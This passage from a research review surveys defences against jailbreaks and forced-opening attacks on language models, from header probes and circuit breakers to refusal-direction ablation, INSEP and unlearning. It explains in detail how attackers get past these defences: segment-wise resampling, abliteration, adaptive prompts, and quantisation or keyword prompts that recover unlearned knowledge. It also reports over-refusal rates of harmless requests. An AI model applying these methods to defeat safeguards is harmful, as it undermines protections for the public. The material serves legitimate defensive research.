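**Probing the header.** The program again inserts the header in a copy, but reads the model's activations at one of the header's tokens instead of generating text. A linear classifier uses these activations to label the answer so far as harmful or not. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, even in a long answer.

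| Gemma 2 9B | AdvBench requests refused after 500 forced tokens | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 12.8% |
| Re-inserted header | 90.8% | 6.2% |
| Probe on the header | 100.0% | 0.4% |

The probe also stayed close to 100% at all depths up to 2,500 tokens and on every open-weight model in the study. Re-inserting the header worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small DeepSeek model, because the copy has to produce an actual refusal.

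A GPT model altered to comply wrote both the harmful texts that trained the probe and the forced openings that tested it, so the probe might partly recognise that model's style. Style can't fully explain the result, because the probe also worked when Gemma wrote the harmful answers itself. Under four attacks that manipulate the request, the probe reduced the success rate on Gemma from above 50% to 2%.

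### Protection in the weights and in the serving loop

These two remedies protect a hosted model well, but not one that an attacker has downloaded. Like an output filter, they depend on a separate program, which runs the checks in the serving loop, the cycle in which software calls the model, picks a token and calls it again. An attacker who runs the model themselves can leave those checks out. The model still computes the activations that the probe would read, but no program acts on them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their method for deployments where the operator controls the software.

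Some defences are split between the model and the program that serves it. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains a model to produce a reset token when its answer has become unsafe, and then to write a safe answer. The serving program deletes everything up to the reset token before the user sees it. An attacker who runs the program can read the deleted part, or mask the reset token so the model can't produce it. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model state how many tokens to go back, which avoids rewriting the whole answer, but the attacker's program can ignore that instruction.

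| Defence | What the weights contribute | What the serving program must do |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery training, including worst-case insertion, Staged-Competence and RECAP | A tendency to refuse after harmful text | Nothing |
| Reset token | A tendency to produce the token | Delete the text before it |
| Re-inserted header | Ordinary refusal after the header | Insert the header, look for a refusal and stop |
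| Probe on the header | Activations that differ for harmful text | Insert the header, run the classifier and stop |

Only what the first row describes still works as intended when the attacker runs the sampler. Even then, the weights provide only a set of probabilities, and the attacker can choose when to sample from them again.

### Keeping the segments that get through

Suppose a harmful answer has 20 segments of a sentence or two each, and the model refuses at the start of every segment with probability 0.95, which is about the rate Qi and colleagues measured after 40 forced tokens. One attempt at the whole answer gets through all 20 segments with probability 0.05^20. An attacker who starts over after each refusal needs about 20^20 attempts, or 10^26.

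An attacker who controls sampling can keep each segment once the model has written it and resample only the next one, instead of starting over. Each segment takes 20 draws on average, so the whole answer takes about 400.

If the model continues with probability q at each of n segments, an attacker who starts over after each refusal needs about (1/q)^n attempts, while one who keeps the accepted segments needs n/q draws.

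| Refusal rate at each segment | Attempts when starting over | Draws when keeping segments |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10^26 | 400 |
| 99% | 10^40 | 2,000 |
| 99.99% | 10^80 | 200,000 |

In the test on invented authors, a one-billion-parameter model generated about 8,000 short answers a minute. At that speed, 400 draws take three seconds and 200,000 take 25 minutes. 10^26 attempts would take about two million times the age of the universe. A larger model would be slower, but the gap between the two methods would remain.

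The reason is the same as for the voucher code when the checkout page confirmed one character at a time. If the model has a 95% chance of refusing at each of 20 points, getting past all of them takes 86 bits of selection. The first attacker has to find all 86 bits at once, while the second finds 4.3 at a time, using a checker that only has to recognise a refusal.

The calculation assumes that the refusal rate is the same at each segment, whatever the model has written before. In practice, the rate may well change with the prefix. The number of draws is then the sum of 1/q over the segments, and the hardest segment mostly determines the total. If the model refuses 19 segments 95% of the time and one segment 99.9999% of the time, the attack takes about a million draws. In principle, a developer could therefore protect an answer by making the model refuse one essential step almost every time.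 The attacker has ways around this, such as forcing the first words of that step or going back to choose a different version of an earlier one. The tests with long openings also suggest that refusal gets weaker later in an answer, in which case the attack would take fewer than 400 draws.

If the 95% is an average over many requests, the attack may fail on some of them and need very few draws on others.

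An answer that gets past the refusals may still be wrong. If each accepted segment is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all 20 segments of an answer are right only 12% of the time. But an attacker who can check the content of each segment can discard the wrong ones along with the refusals.

### What near-certain refusal costs

A developer could try to push the refusal rate higher still, but would have to refuse more harmless requests to do so. We can estimate the price with a simple model. Suppose that the network gives each request a harmfulness score and refuses above a threshold, and that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two normal distributions with the same spread. Suppose also that the threshold that refuses 95% of harmful requests refuses 1% of harmless ones. This puts the two averages 3.97 standard deviations apart. Lowering the threshold to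 refuse more harmful requests then has the following effect:

| Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1% |
| 99% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 40% |

Refusal at every depth makes mistaken refusals more common because the model gets many chances to refuse a harmless request. If the model had a 1% chance of mistakenly refusing at each of 20 segments, and the mistakes were independent, 18% of harmless answers would be cut off. The real figure would be lower if the mistakes are correlated, which they probably are, since a request that looks suspicious at one point tends to look suspicious at the next. A mistaken refusal ends the answer for an honest user of a chat website, but an attacker running the model at home can sample again.

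*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) gives some direct evidence of this trade-off. It tested a crude method in which the serving program made Llama 3.1 8B begin every answer with a refusal. A judge model then rated 99.0% of the answers to AdvBench requests as safe, but only 74.5% on Sorry-Bench, a more varied set of harmful requests. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 29% on one benchmark and from 11% to 23.7% on another.

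In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace many mistaken refusals to harmless wording in harmful training requests. The model learns to associate both the harmful content and the harmless wording with refusing. A model trained to keep one novel's ending secret might therefore refuse to discuss the ending of any detective story. Xue and colleagues propose explicitly accounting for these harmless cues during training.

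A network that separates harmful from harmless requests better can refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. RECAP did this, and the probe on the header did it even more clearly. In the simple model, refusing 99.99% of harmful requests and only 1% of harmless ones would require the averages to be about 6 standard deviations apart instead of 4.

Nobody has shown that a model refuses 99.99% of the time from every partial answer. Kumar and colleagues' test used 400 requests, so even a perfect score would show only that the average failure rate is below about 0.75%. Showing a 99.99% refusal rate from just one partial answer would take about 30,000 samples without a failure.

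## Defences that act on internal representations

A model that usually refuses at every point in a response will still sometimes produce harmful text, and an attacker can keep that text. Some researchers have therefore tried to make it useless. If a model produces gibberish whenever it starts on harmful content, an attacker gains nothing by forcing the first words of a response or sampling again.

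These defences work on activations. At each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, and each layer reads this vector and adds its results to it. In Llama 3 8B, the vector has 4,096 dimensions. A defence could use the signal of harm that Kwon found in a model's activations.

### Circuit breakers

The best-known defence of this kind comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They train a small addition to a finished model's weights and keep a frozen copy of the original for comparison. Let a be the original model's activation at some layer and b the new model's activation on the same text. On harmful text, training minimises the rerouting loss

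L_s = max(0, a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖))

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activation is (3, 4), for instance, a new activation of (4, −3) brings the loss to zero. On ordinary text, training minimises the retain loss L_r = ‖a − b‖, which keeps the activations where they were. The total at step t of T is

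L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_s + α(t/2T) · L_r

so training begins with disruption alone and ends with equal weight on both terms. Zou and colleagues developed the method from RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations towards a random direction.

Some of the harmful training texts are answers without the requests that prompted them, because a model that already refuses harmful requests would otherwise seldom reach the internal state that the training is meant to disrupt. This also teaches the model to react to the content of an answer, regardless of who wrote its opening.

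In the detective example, the refusal-trained model still names the butler 90% of the time once its answer starts with *sure*. A working circuit breaker would return that figure to 50% or make the model output nonsense instead. The attacker would then learn nothing about the culprit from the model, however many samples they drew.

Rotating every harmful activation by 90 degrees would reduce the loss to zero without destroying any information. The defence works only because the later layers can't use the rotated activations.

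The first results were very good:

| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Success before | Success with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Forced opening | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Optimised input vectors in place of words | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Editing activations to suppress refusal | 91.2% | 8.7% |

The model's average score on a set of capability benchmarks fell only from 68.8 to 68.3, but refusals in a sample of ordinary conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Zou and colleagues also examined the model's activations during a forced opening. From layer 10 on, the activations diverged sharply in direction from the original model's before the model had written any tokens of its own.

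### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, keep refusal as the goal but train it while an adversary interferes with the model's activations. Write the model as two stages, where f turns text into activations and g turns activations into next-token probabilities. For a harmful request x with a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ, each round has two steps:

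1. Find the change δ, no larger than a set size, that makes g(f(x) + δ) favour ỹ most strongly.
2. Keep δ in place and adjust the weights so that the model favours y.

This is the targeted version. Training against an untargeted adversary, which only tries to make y less likely, gave comparable protection against some attacks and much worse protection against others. Because activations vary continuously, the search takes little computation. R2D2, which trains against attack strings instead, took over 700 times as much.

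On Llama 3 8B, attacks that wrote the opening of the model's answer succeeded 48.8% of the time before training and 13.5% after ordinary refusal training. The rate fell to 6.8% when Sheshadri and colleagues added adversarial perturbations during training, at the input and in four inner layers. The perturbations in the inner layers changed only the activations on the request, so the protection carried over to answers whose openings the attacker had written. The MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

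Latent adversarial training still produces a model that refuses harmful requests. Unlike circuit breakers, it includes no loss term that makes an answer less useful once an attacker has got past the refusal.

### The refusal direction

An attacker with the weights can also edit the model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed that a simple edit disables refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations just after the instruction, and averaged each group. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a vector r, and dividing r by its length gives the refusal direction r̂. They computed a candidate at each layer and several token positions, and kept the one that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added.

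To remove the direction from an activation x, they subtract the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the averages are (5, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. Their difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average has a component of 7 along r̂, so the projection turns it into (5, 5) − 7 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The harmless average has a component of 2, and it also becomes (0.8, −0.6). The two averages are now identical, so a later layer that compared them would have no basis for triggering a refusal for one and not the other.

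The attacker can build the same operation into the weights. If a matrix W writes to the residual stream, replace it with

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

For any input v, W′v equals Wv minus its component along r̂. The residual stream is a sum of such outputs, so once the attacker has edited every matrix and bias that writes to it, no activation in it has a component along r̂. Abliteration usually refers to this permanent edit. It needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers.

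Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a direction in the internal activations whose removal made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% after the direction was removed. Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% under its developer's default system prompt and 79.9% without it, and someone running the model on their own hardware can leave that prompt out. These figures were measured with greedy decoding, so an attacker who also resampled might get more harmful answers.

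Refusal may involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, and some components of refusal remained after ablation. In a few small models, Kwon found that no single direction predicted the decision to refuse very well, though a classifier using all the activations did better. Later attacks therefore remove several directions at once.

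### INSEP

Abliteration depends on a good estimate of r̂. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to deny the attacker that estimate by training the model until harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction. Let p(x) be the component of a request's activation along r̂. For a batch U of harmful requests and a batch S of harmless ones, they measure separability as

d = (E_U[p] − E_S[p])² / (Var_U[p] + Var_S[p])

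In the two-dimensional example, the averages of p are 7 and 2. If each group has a variance of 1, then d = 25/2 = 12.5. If training brings the averages to 4.6 and 4.4 with the same variances, d falls to 0.02. The difference between the averages is then mostly noise, and removing a noisy direction from a space of thousands of dimensions does little.

A model could make d small by losing the ability to refuse, so INSEP adds three other loss terms. The first preserves the model's refusals, and the second preserves its answers to harmless requests. The third is Qi and colleagues' recovery training, which uses 86 forced openings that agree to help. At each step, an adversary takes 128 requests of each kind and picks the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart. The model then trains on those.

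On Llama 3.2 1B, a harmful request originally had a larger component along r̂ than a harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 49%, about chance. A different direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but removing it didn't disable refusal either. Refusal must therefore depend on something that neither projection removes.

Brugere and colleagues tested the defence with five attacks. **Ablation** is the edit described above. **Affine concept editing** removes the same direction but adds an offset. **Self-organising-map ablation** finds and removes several local directions. **Heretic** is a public tool that searches for the best layer, strength and number of directions. The fifth attack is a **forced opening**.

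The table gives average harm scores over eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, where 0 is harmless and 1 is full compliance.

| Defence | Forced opening | Ablation | Affine editing | Several directions | Heretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
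| INSEP | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

A model that answers everything with gibberish would also score 0 for harm, so the composite score combines harm with measures of usefulness. On this composite, where 1 is best, INSEP averages 0.80 and the runner-up 0.56. Leaving forced openings out of the harm score changes these to 0.79 and 0.54, so INSEP's lead doesn't depend on forced openings, for which a defence is easily available.

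The comparison is probably unfair to circuit breakers, because Brugere and colleagues retrained every defence with default settings. The circuit breakers changed almost nothing on Qwen2.5 7B, but their effect on Mistral 7B was so strong that 38% of the model's replies were incoherent.

INSEP has little effect on capability. Qwen2.5 7B scored 78.3% on MMLU with INSEP and 78.2% without it, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. Phi-4 was the exception, refusing about 22% of harmless requests.

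The protection is narrower than it appears in the table. INSEP normally trains on activations at the last token of the prompt, but an attacker can estimate the direction at an earlier token. On Llama 3.2 1B, an attacker who searched the last five positions raised the worst harm score to 0.33, and training on all five positions lowered it to 0.13. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses optimisation to search for a new direction in the defended model.

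### Forced openings and edited activations are separate tests

An attacker who controls only sampling can force the opening of a response but cannot perform ablation, which requires access to the activations or weights. A defence may perform differently against these two attacks, and an average over all attacks can hide the difference.

Latent adversarial training protected Qwen2.5 7B far better against a forced opening, where the harm score was 0.002, than against ablation (0.61) or Heretic (0.86). The adversary in training makes small changes at a few layers, which may prepare the model poorly for the removal of a direction from every layer.

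Circuit breakers can fail in the same way. Brugere and colleagues also tried 100 settings for circuit breakers on Qwen2.5 7B. The best version scored 0.01 after a forced opening but 0.82 after ablation, about the same as the undefended model. That version scored only 0.01 after Heretic, which is usually the stronger attack, so a single training run is limited evidence.

INSEP's own parts also separate the two properties. Brugere and colleagues retrained it on Qwen2.5 7B with one loss term missing:

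| Training | Forced opening | Ablation | Heretic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Full INSEP | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Without recovery training | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Without the separability term | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Without the separability term, the model resists forced openings just as well but loses much of its resistance to edits. Recovery training improves resistance to both, perhaps because it spreads refusal over more of the answer.

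Even among attacks that rely on controlling sampling, the INSEP tests cover only some. They used short openings in which the model starts a document with a suitable title or agrees to help. Struppek and colleagues found that such openings are a fairly weak attack on large recent models. The tests also left out long harmful openings, text inserted in the middle of a refusal, and repeated sampling from one partial answer.

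### Adaptive attacks on circuit breakers

An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs or tunes it for a particular defence. Circuit breakers did well against some strong attacks that were not adaptive. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) used a model to generate attack strings and tried 200 on each request. Against a Llama 2 7B with circuit breakers, the attack succeeded on none of 100 requests in one test set and 10 of 520 in another.

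Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got a very different result with attacks that learn from feedback. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and related attacks and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 100% of requests against circuit breakers. It changed only the text of the prompt, so it didn't need a forced opening or access to activations. The prompt is part of the prefix, so circuit breakers fail against an attacker with full sampling control even if they stop every forced opening.

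*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) retested the attack that replaces words with optimised input vectors. A better optimiser and starting point raised the success rate from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3 8B and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral 7B. The rate reached 100% on both models when Schwinn and Geisler also drew 20 answers per request over the course of the attack, so the disruption evidently did not remove every useful answer. An attacker needs more than control of sampling to set input vectors directly, and Schwinn and Geisler consider the attack relevant mainly to open-weight models.

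Cygnet, a Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other protections, fared better in one test of repeated sampling. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) tried 6,000 randomly altered versions of each request and succeeded on only 5% of requests. Success rose to 67% (86% in a figure caption) when the attackers added instructions that made Cygnet copy the request's odd formatting. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), human testers obtained 169 of 240 harmful behaviours (70.4%) over several turns of conversation, before the circuit breaker triggered. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of zero on Cygnet for every attack but one.

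### Whether the harmful state can be avoided

Zou and colleagues expected circuit breakers to work against unfamiliar attacks because, on their account, the internal state that produces a harmful output doesn't depend on the attack that elicits it. The defence can also act at each step of the answer, so an attacker would have to keep control throughout. The best evidence for this is the change in activations during a forced opening and the drop in attack success from 84.9% to 3.3%. But that evidence covers only the route the attacker took in those tests, and their detailed analysis of activations covers only a few short openings, so it doesn't establish that the disruption works at every depth.

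Critics reply that a model can reach the same content from a different internal state. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and builds on the model's own replies. An automated form of the attack that could rewind the conversation up to ten times succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against Zou and colleagues' version of Llama 3 8B.

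Bullwinkel and colleagues closely studied five conversations in which the attack succeeded. They used a classifier trained on the model's activations, which distinguished harmful from harmless text in single exchanges with 99.9% accuracy. They kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation was included. When more was included, the classifier generally marked fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. Pasting the whole conversation into one prompt gave nearly identical results, so an attacker who writes the entire prefix can produce the same effect.

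This contradicts the idea that harmful content always comes with the same internal state. But the classifier had seen only single exchanges, so it may have labelled the content harmless just because it was unfamiliar. This makes little difference to the defence, since the circuit breaker had also learned from single exchanges and also failed to trigger. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on single-turn conversations, and their own tests show that protection against one category of harm depends on how closely the training examples resemble it.

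The critics also claim that the knowledge is still in the weights. Finding a new way to elicit a harmful answer supports this only if the answer is correct, and the judges in these studies mostly score compliance. Fine-tuning gives somewhat better evidence. On Llama 3.2 1B, Brugere and colleagues found that 100 steps of training on harmful examples brought harm scores to between 0.71 and 0.79 for models defended with circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and INSEP, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model. Such brief training is more likely to have restored access to old knowledge than to have taught the subject afresh. These scores still measure compliance, though, so a direct test needs questions with checkable answers.

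## Removing knowledge after training

If unlearning removes the chosen knowledge from a trained model, an attacker who gets past every refusal gains nothing, because the model can only guess at the answer. Researchers can test whether the knowledge is gone by asking questions with checkable answers, which is a more direct test than the defences above allow. Their results suggest that most current methods hide the knowledge but leave much of it in the weights.

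### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning research divides a model's training data into a forget set and a retain set, and compares the unlearned model with a reference model retrained on the retain set alone. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual distinction between exact unlearning, which requires the unlearned model's weights to match the reference model's, and approximate unlearning, which requires only similar output distributions.

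Exact unlearning would protect against every attacker, since even someone who downloaded the weights would have only a retrained model. Lee and colleagues consider it impractical for large language models. Approximate unlearning could be enough against an attacker who controls only sampling, because that attacker sees only output distributions. But the unlearned model's distribution would have to be very close to the reference model's after every prefix. Even if the unlearned model never gave a token more than 1.1 times its probability under the reference model, a 40-token secret could still be 1.1^40, or about 45, times as likely, a gain of 5.5 bits.

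In practice, researchers compare the unlearned model with the retrained reference on a fixed list of questions. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard test for TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. The test compares statistics of the two models' answers, and the paper counts a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Such a p-value means only that the test found no clear difference on at most 300 questions. For dangerous knowledge, there is usually no retrained reference, and the forget set is a sample of relevant documents, not everything the model was trained on about the subject.

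### Lowering the probability of the answer

Gradient ascent, the most direct method, runs ordinary training in reverse. For questions x and answers y in the forget set, it minimises

L_GA = E[log p(y | x)]

which makes each answer less likely. The push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, as in ordinary training but in the opposite direction, so it gets stronger as the token gets rarer. In the detective example, where the model names the butler 90% of the time after *sure*, the push starts at 0.1 and approaches 1 as his name disappears. Nothing in the loss tells training to stop. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the model's general ability soon collapsed and its answers turned to gibberish. GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

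Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push fade. It takes the DPO loss, drops the preferred answer and keeps the rejected one:

L_NPO = (2/β) · E[log(1 + (p(y | x) / p_0(y | x))^β)]

where p_0 is the original model and β is a constant. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p_0^β)

which is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes rarer. The table shows the push on *butler* with β = 0.1, a common setting.

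| Probability of *butler* | Push under gradient ascent | Push under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| One in a million | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 10^-20 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With β = 1, the push would already have fallen to 0.02 when the probability reached 1%. For a simple classifier, Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. On TOFU, NPO combined with training on the retain set gave fluent sentences with the wrong details. Of the methods they compared, only this combination passed the test for forgetting 20 authors while largely preserving the model's usefulness. BLUR-NPO, which appeared in the leak@k results, is a variant of NPO.

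Neither loss includes a target for the answer's probability. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that NPO does not require a specified replacement answer. A model that never read the novel would name the butler half the time. If training stops when his probability is 1%, his name still appears in about one of every 100 samples, and an attacker can treat its rarity as a clue that he is the answer.

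Lee and colleagues trained a model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, then tried to remove its knowledge of Korean. The model's loss on Korean text, the average of −log p for the next token, started at 3.5. GradDiff raised it to between 30.6 and 35.1, depending on the learning rate. Picking uniformly from the model's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give a loss of 12.5, so GradDiff suppressed Korean enough to make a typical Korean token at least 70 million times less likely than under uniform picking.

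Another method, MaxEnt, does have a target, a uniform distribution on the forget set, and it brought the loss to between 11.3 and 12.4. A model trained only on English would also assign Korean text a low probability, so these figures don't show which method came closer to the retrained reference. But an attacker would see very different distributions from two models that both seem to have forgotten Korean.

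### Scrambling activations with RMU

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) together with their multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write its loss as

L = E‖a(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · E‖a(x_r) − a_0(x_r)‖²

Here a is the activation at a chosen layer of the model being trained, and a_0 is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model. On hazardous text x_f, the first term moves a at every token towards c·u, where u is a random direction and c is a constant. On harmless text x_r, the second term keeps a close to a_0.

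Since RMU's loss doesn't include any answers, it doesn't specifically lower the probability of the correct one. The later layers have to compute next-token probabilities from an activation that carries little information about the text, so the output can range from a random choice among four options to gibberish. This leaves the attacker fewer clues than gradient ascent does, as long as their prefix triggers the scrambling. Otherwise, the later layers can work as before.

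Li and colleagues also describe a version called CUT, which uses the difference between the model's activations when a prompt casts it as a novice and as an expert, instead of a random direction. They changed the weights of only three layers, so whatever the model stores in other layers stays in place. On Zephyr 7B, CUT reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%, where chance is 25%. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the model also lost much of its harmless knowledge of virology and computer security.

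These scores depend only on which of the letters A to D gets the highest probability. This is a form of greedy decoding, and it ignores the probabilities of the other letters and anything the model might write in its own words. Li and colleagues also ran two other tests. Linear classifiers trained on the activations did only slightly better than chance. GCG, the automated search for attack strings, extracted the answers to two questions from the original Yi 34B in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. Neither test predicted that human testers would later jailbreak RMU models by hand.

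Newer work still relies on multiple-choice accuracy. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both use it to measure forgetting on WMDP.

### Telling hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

One way to test unlearning is to fine-tune the model on the forgotten material and see how quickly the knowledge returns. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used small-scale retraining of this kind and was among the first papers to show that unlearning methods were vulnerable to attacks that should fail if the information were gone. But if the attacker's training data includes the answers, the model may have newly learned some of the knowledge that seems to return.

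*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a way to avoid this. For example, if a model has unlearned the endings of 100 unrelated detective stories, we can retrain it on 80 of them and ask about the other 20. The 80 endings contain no clues to the other 20, so if the model now gets those right, the answers must have still been in its weights, and retraining only undid whatever kept the model from using them.

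They state the goal in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

so that the final weights would be no different, apart from chance, if history had gone the other way. Every output is computed from the weights, so no choice of prefix and no number of samples could then reveal Y.

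The experiments tested GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers as ways to remove facts from Llama 3 8B. The facts included the years of historical events and WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. The unlearned models were retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method, among unlearned models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material.

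The recovery rate counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a model with no knowledge would still get a recovery rate of 31% by guessing. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%, which keeps about four fifths of the original's lead over guessing, so most of the knowledge was still there.

The result was different for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning and then removed. The recovery rate was below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers, though still high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so little of the information seems to have survived those two methods. TOFU also uses facts added by fine-tuning, so a method that does well on it may do much worse on knowledge from pretraining.

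To check that their test can detect hidden facts, researchers built a model known to contain some. They stored birthdays in the first half of the layers, froze that half, and trained only the second half to forget them. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss facts that are each hidden in a different way, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove removal.

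Retraining is a form of tampering, which an attacker who controls only sampling cannot do. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that making information hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety. Their result shows that the answers are in the weights, but it does not show that some prefix would elicit them.

### Recovering answers by changing the prompt

Zhang, Qian and colleagues tested whether a prefix can do this. They first measured how much each word of a question contributes to the answer. The contribution of a word is

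C = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without that word)

with the log-probability averaged over the tokens of the answer y. When an unlearned model got an answer wrong, the words that mattered most were often no longer the ones that had mattered in the original model. On questions about BBC news articles, the two sets of words matched in 70% of cases where the model still gave the right answer and in 35% of cases where it didn't.

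Their recovery method, FocusOnKey, adds a short instruction to concentrate on the words that mattered in the original model. It changes only the prompt and uses greedy decoding. They compared it with drawing several samples from the unchanged prompt, as Scholten and colleagues proposed. The table gives the share of apparently forgotten answers that each approach recovered, averaged over six unlearning methods.

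| Forgotten material | Sampling | Keyword prompts, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 33.8% | 51.2% |
| Harry Potter books | 15.3% | 30.7% |
| WMDP biology | 31.3% | 54.4% |

Keyword prompts recovered 1.5 to 2 times as much. So an answer that was rare after the ordinary prompt can be the most likely one after a slightly different prompt, and a test that samples many times from one wording will miss it.

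The comparison somewhat overstates how well the keyword prompts work. The method tries many combinations of the important words and counts a success if any combination works. Five words have 31 combinations, so even with greedy decoding the attacker may make many attempts, and needs a checker to know which one succeeded. On multiple-choice questions, repeated attempts will also hit the right letter by luck. Finding the important words requires access to the original model, and the method uses only questions that the original answered correctly. Someone who downloads an unlearned model may not have the original, though they could still try combinations of words from the question.

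A benchmark by Qian and colleagues, which shares several authors with this study, found the opposite ranking in August 2026. They ran both attacks on three models with six unlearning methods, for 18 combinations. Taking five samples at temperature 0.8 on direct questions recovered more than keyword prompts did in 13 of the 18. The averages were 46% for sampling and 37% for keyword prompts. The two studies share two of their three models but used different questions and partly different unlearning methods, so neither attack is reliably stronger. A fair evaluation has to include both, and an attacker can combine them by sampling several answers to the keyword prompts.

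Qian and colleagues also tested unlearned facts indirectly. For example, when the model had unlearned someone's country of citizenship, they asked which continent that country is on. Under sampling, these questions had a higher recovery rate than direct ones in 14 of the 18 combinations. They take this as a sign that unlearning suppresses direct recall but leaves the deeper connections between facts intact. But there are only a few continents, so a model with no knowledge of the person would often name the right one within five tries. Without results for a retrained reference, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from guessing.

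A third attack in the benchmark rounds the weights to four bits. In models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, this brought back 78% to 87% of the answers to direct questions. Rounding adds no information about the forgotten facts, so the result supports Deeb and Roger's conclusion that much of the knowledge is still in the weights.

Some methods resisted all three attacks but made the model less capable. On Llama 3.1 8B, PALU, which evens out the highest token scores at sensitive points in an answer, kept recovery below 13%. It also halved the model's score on a set of reasoning tasks. RMU preserved 99% of the reasoning score, but five samples were enough to recover 74% of the forgotten answers to direct questions.

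### Training a fresh network on the outputs

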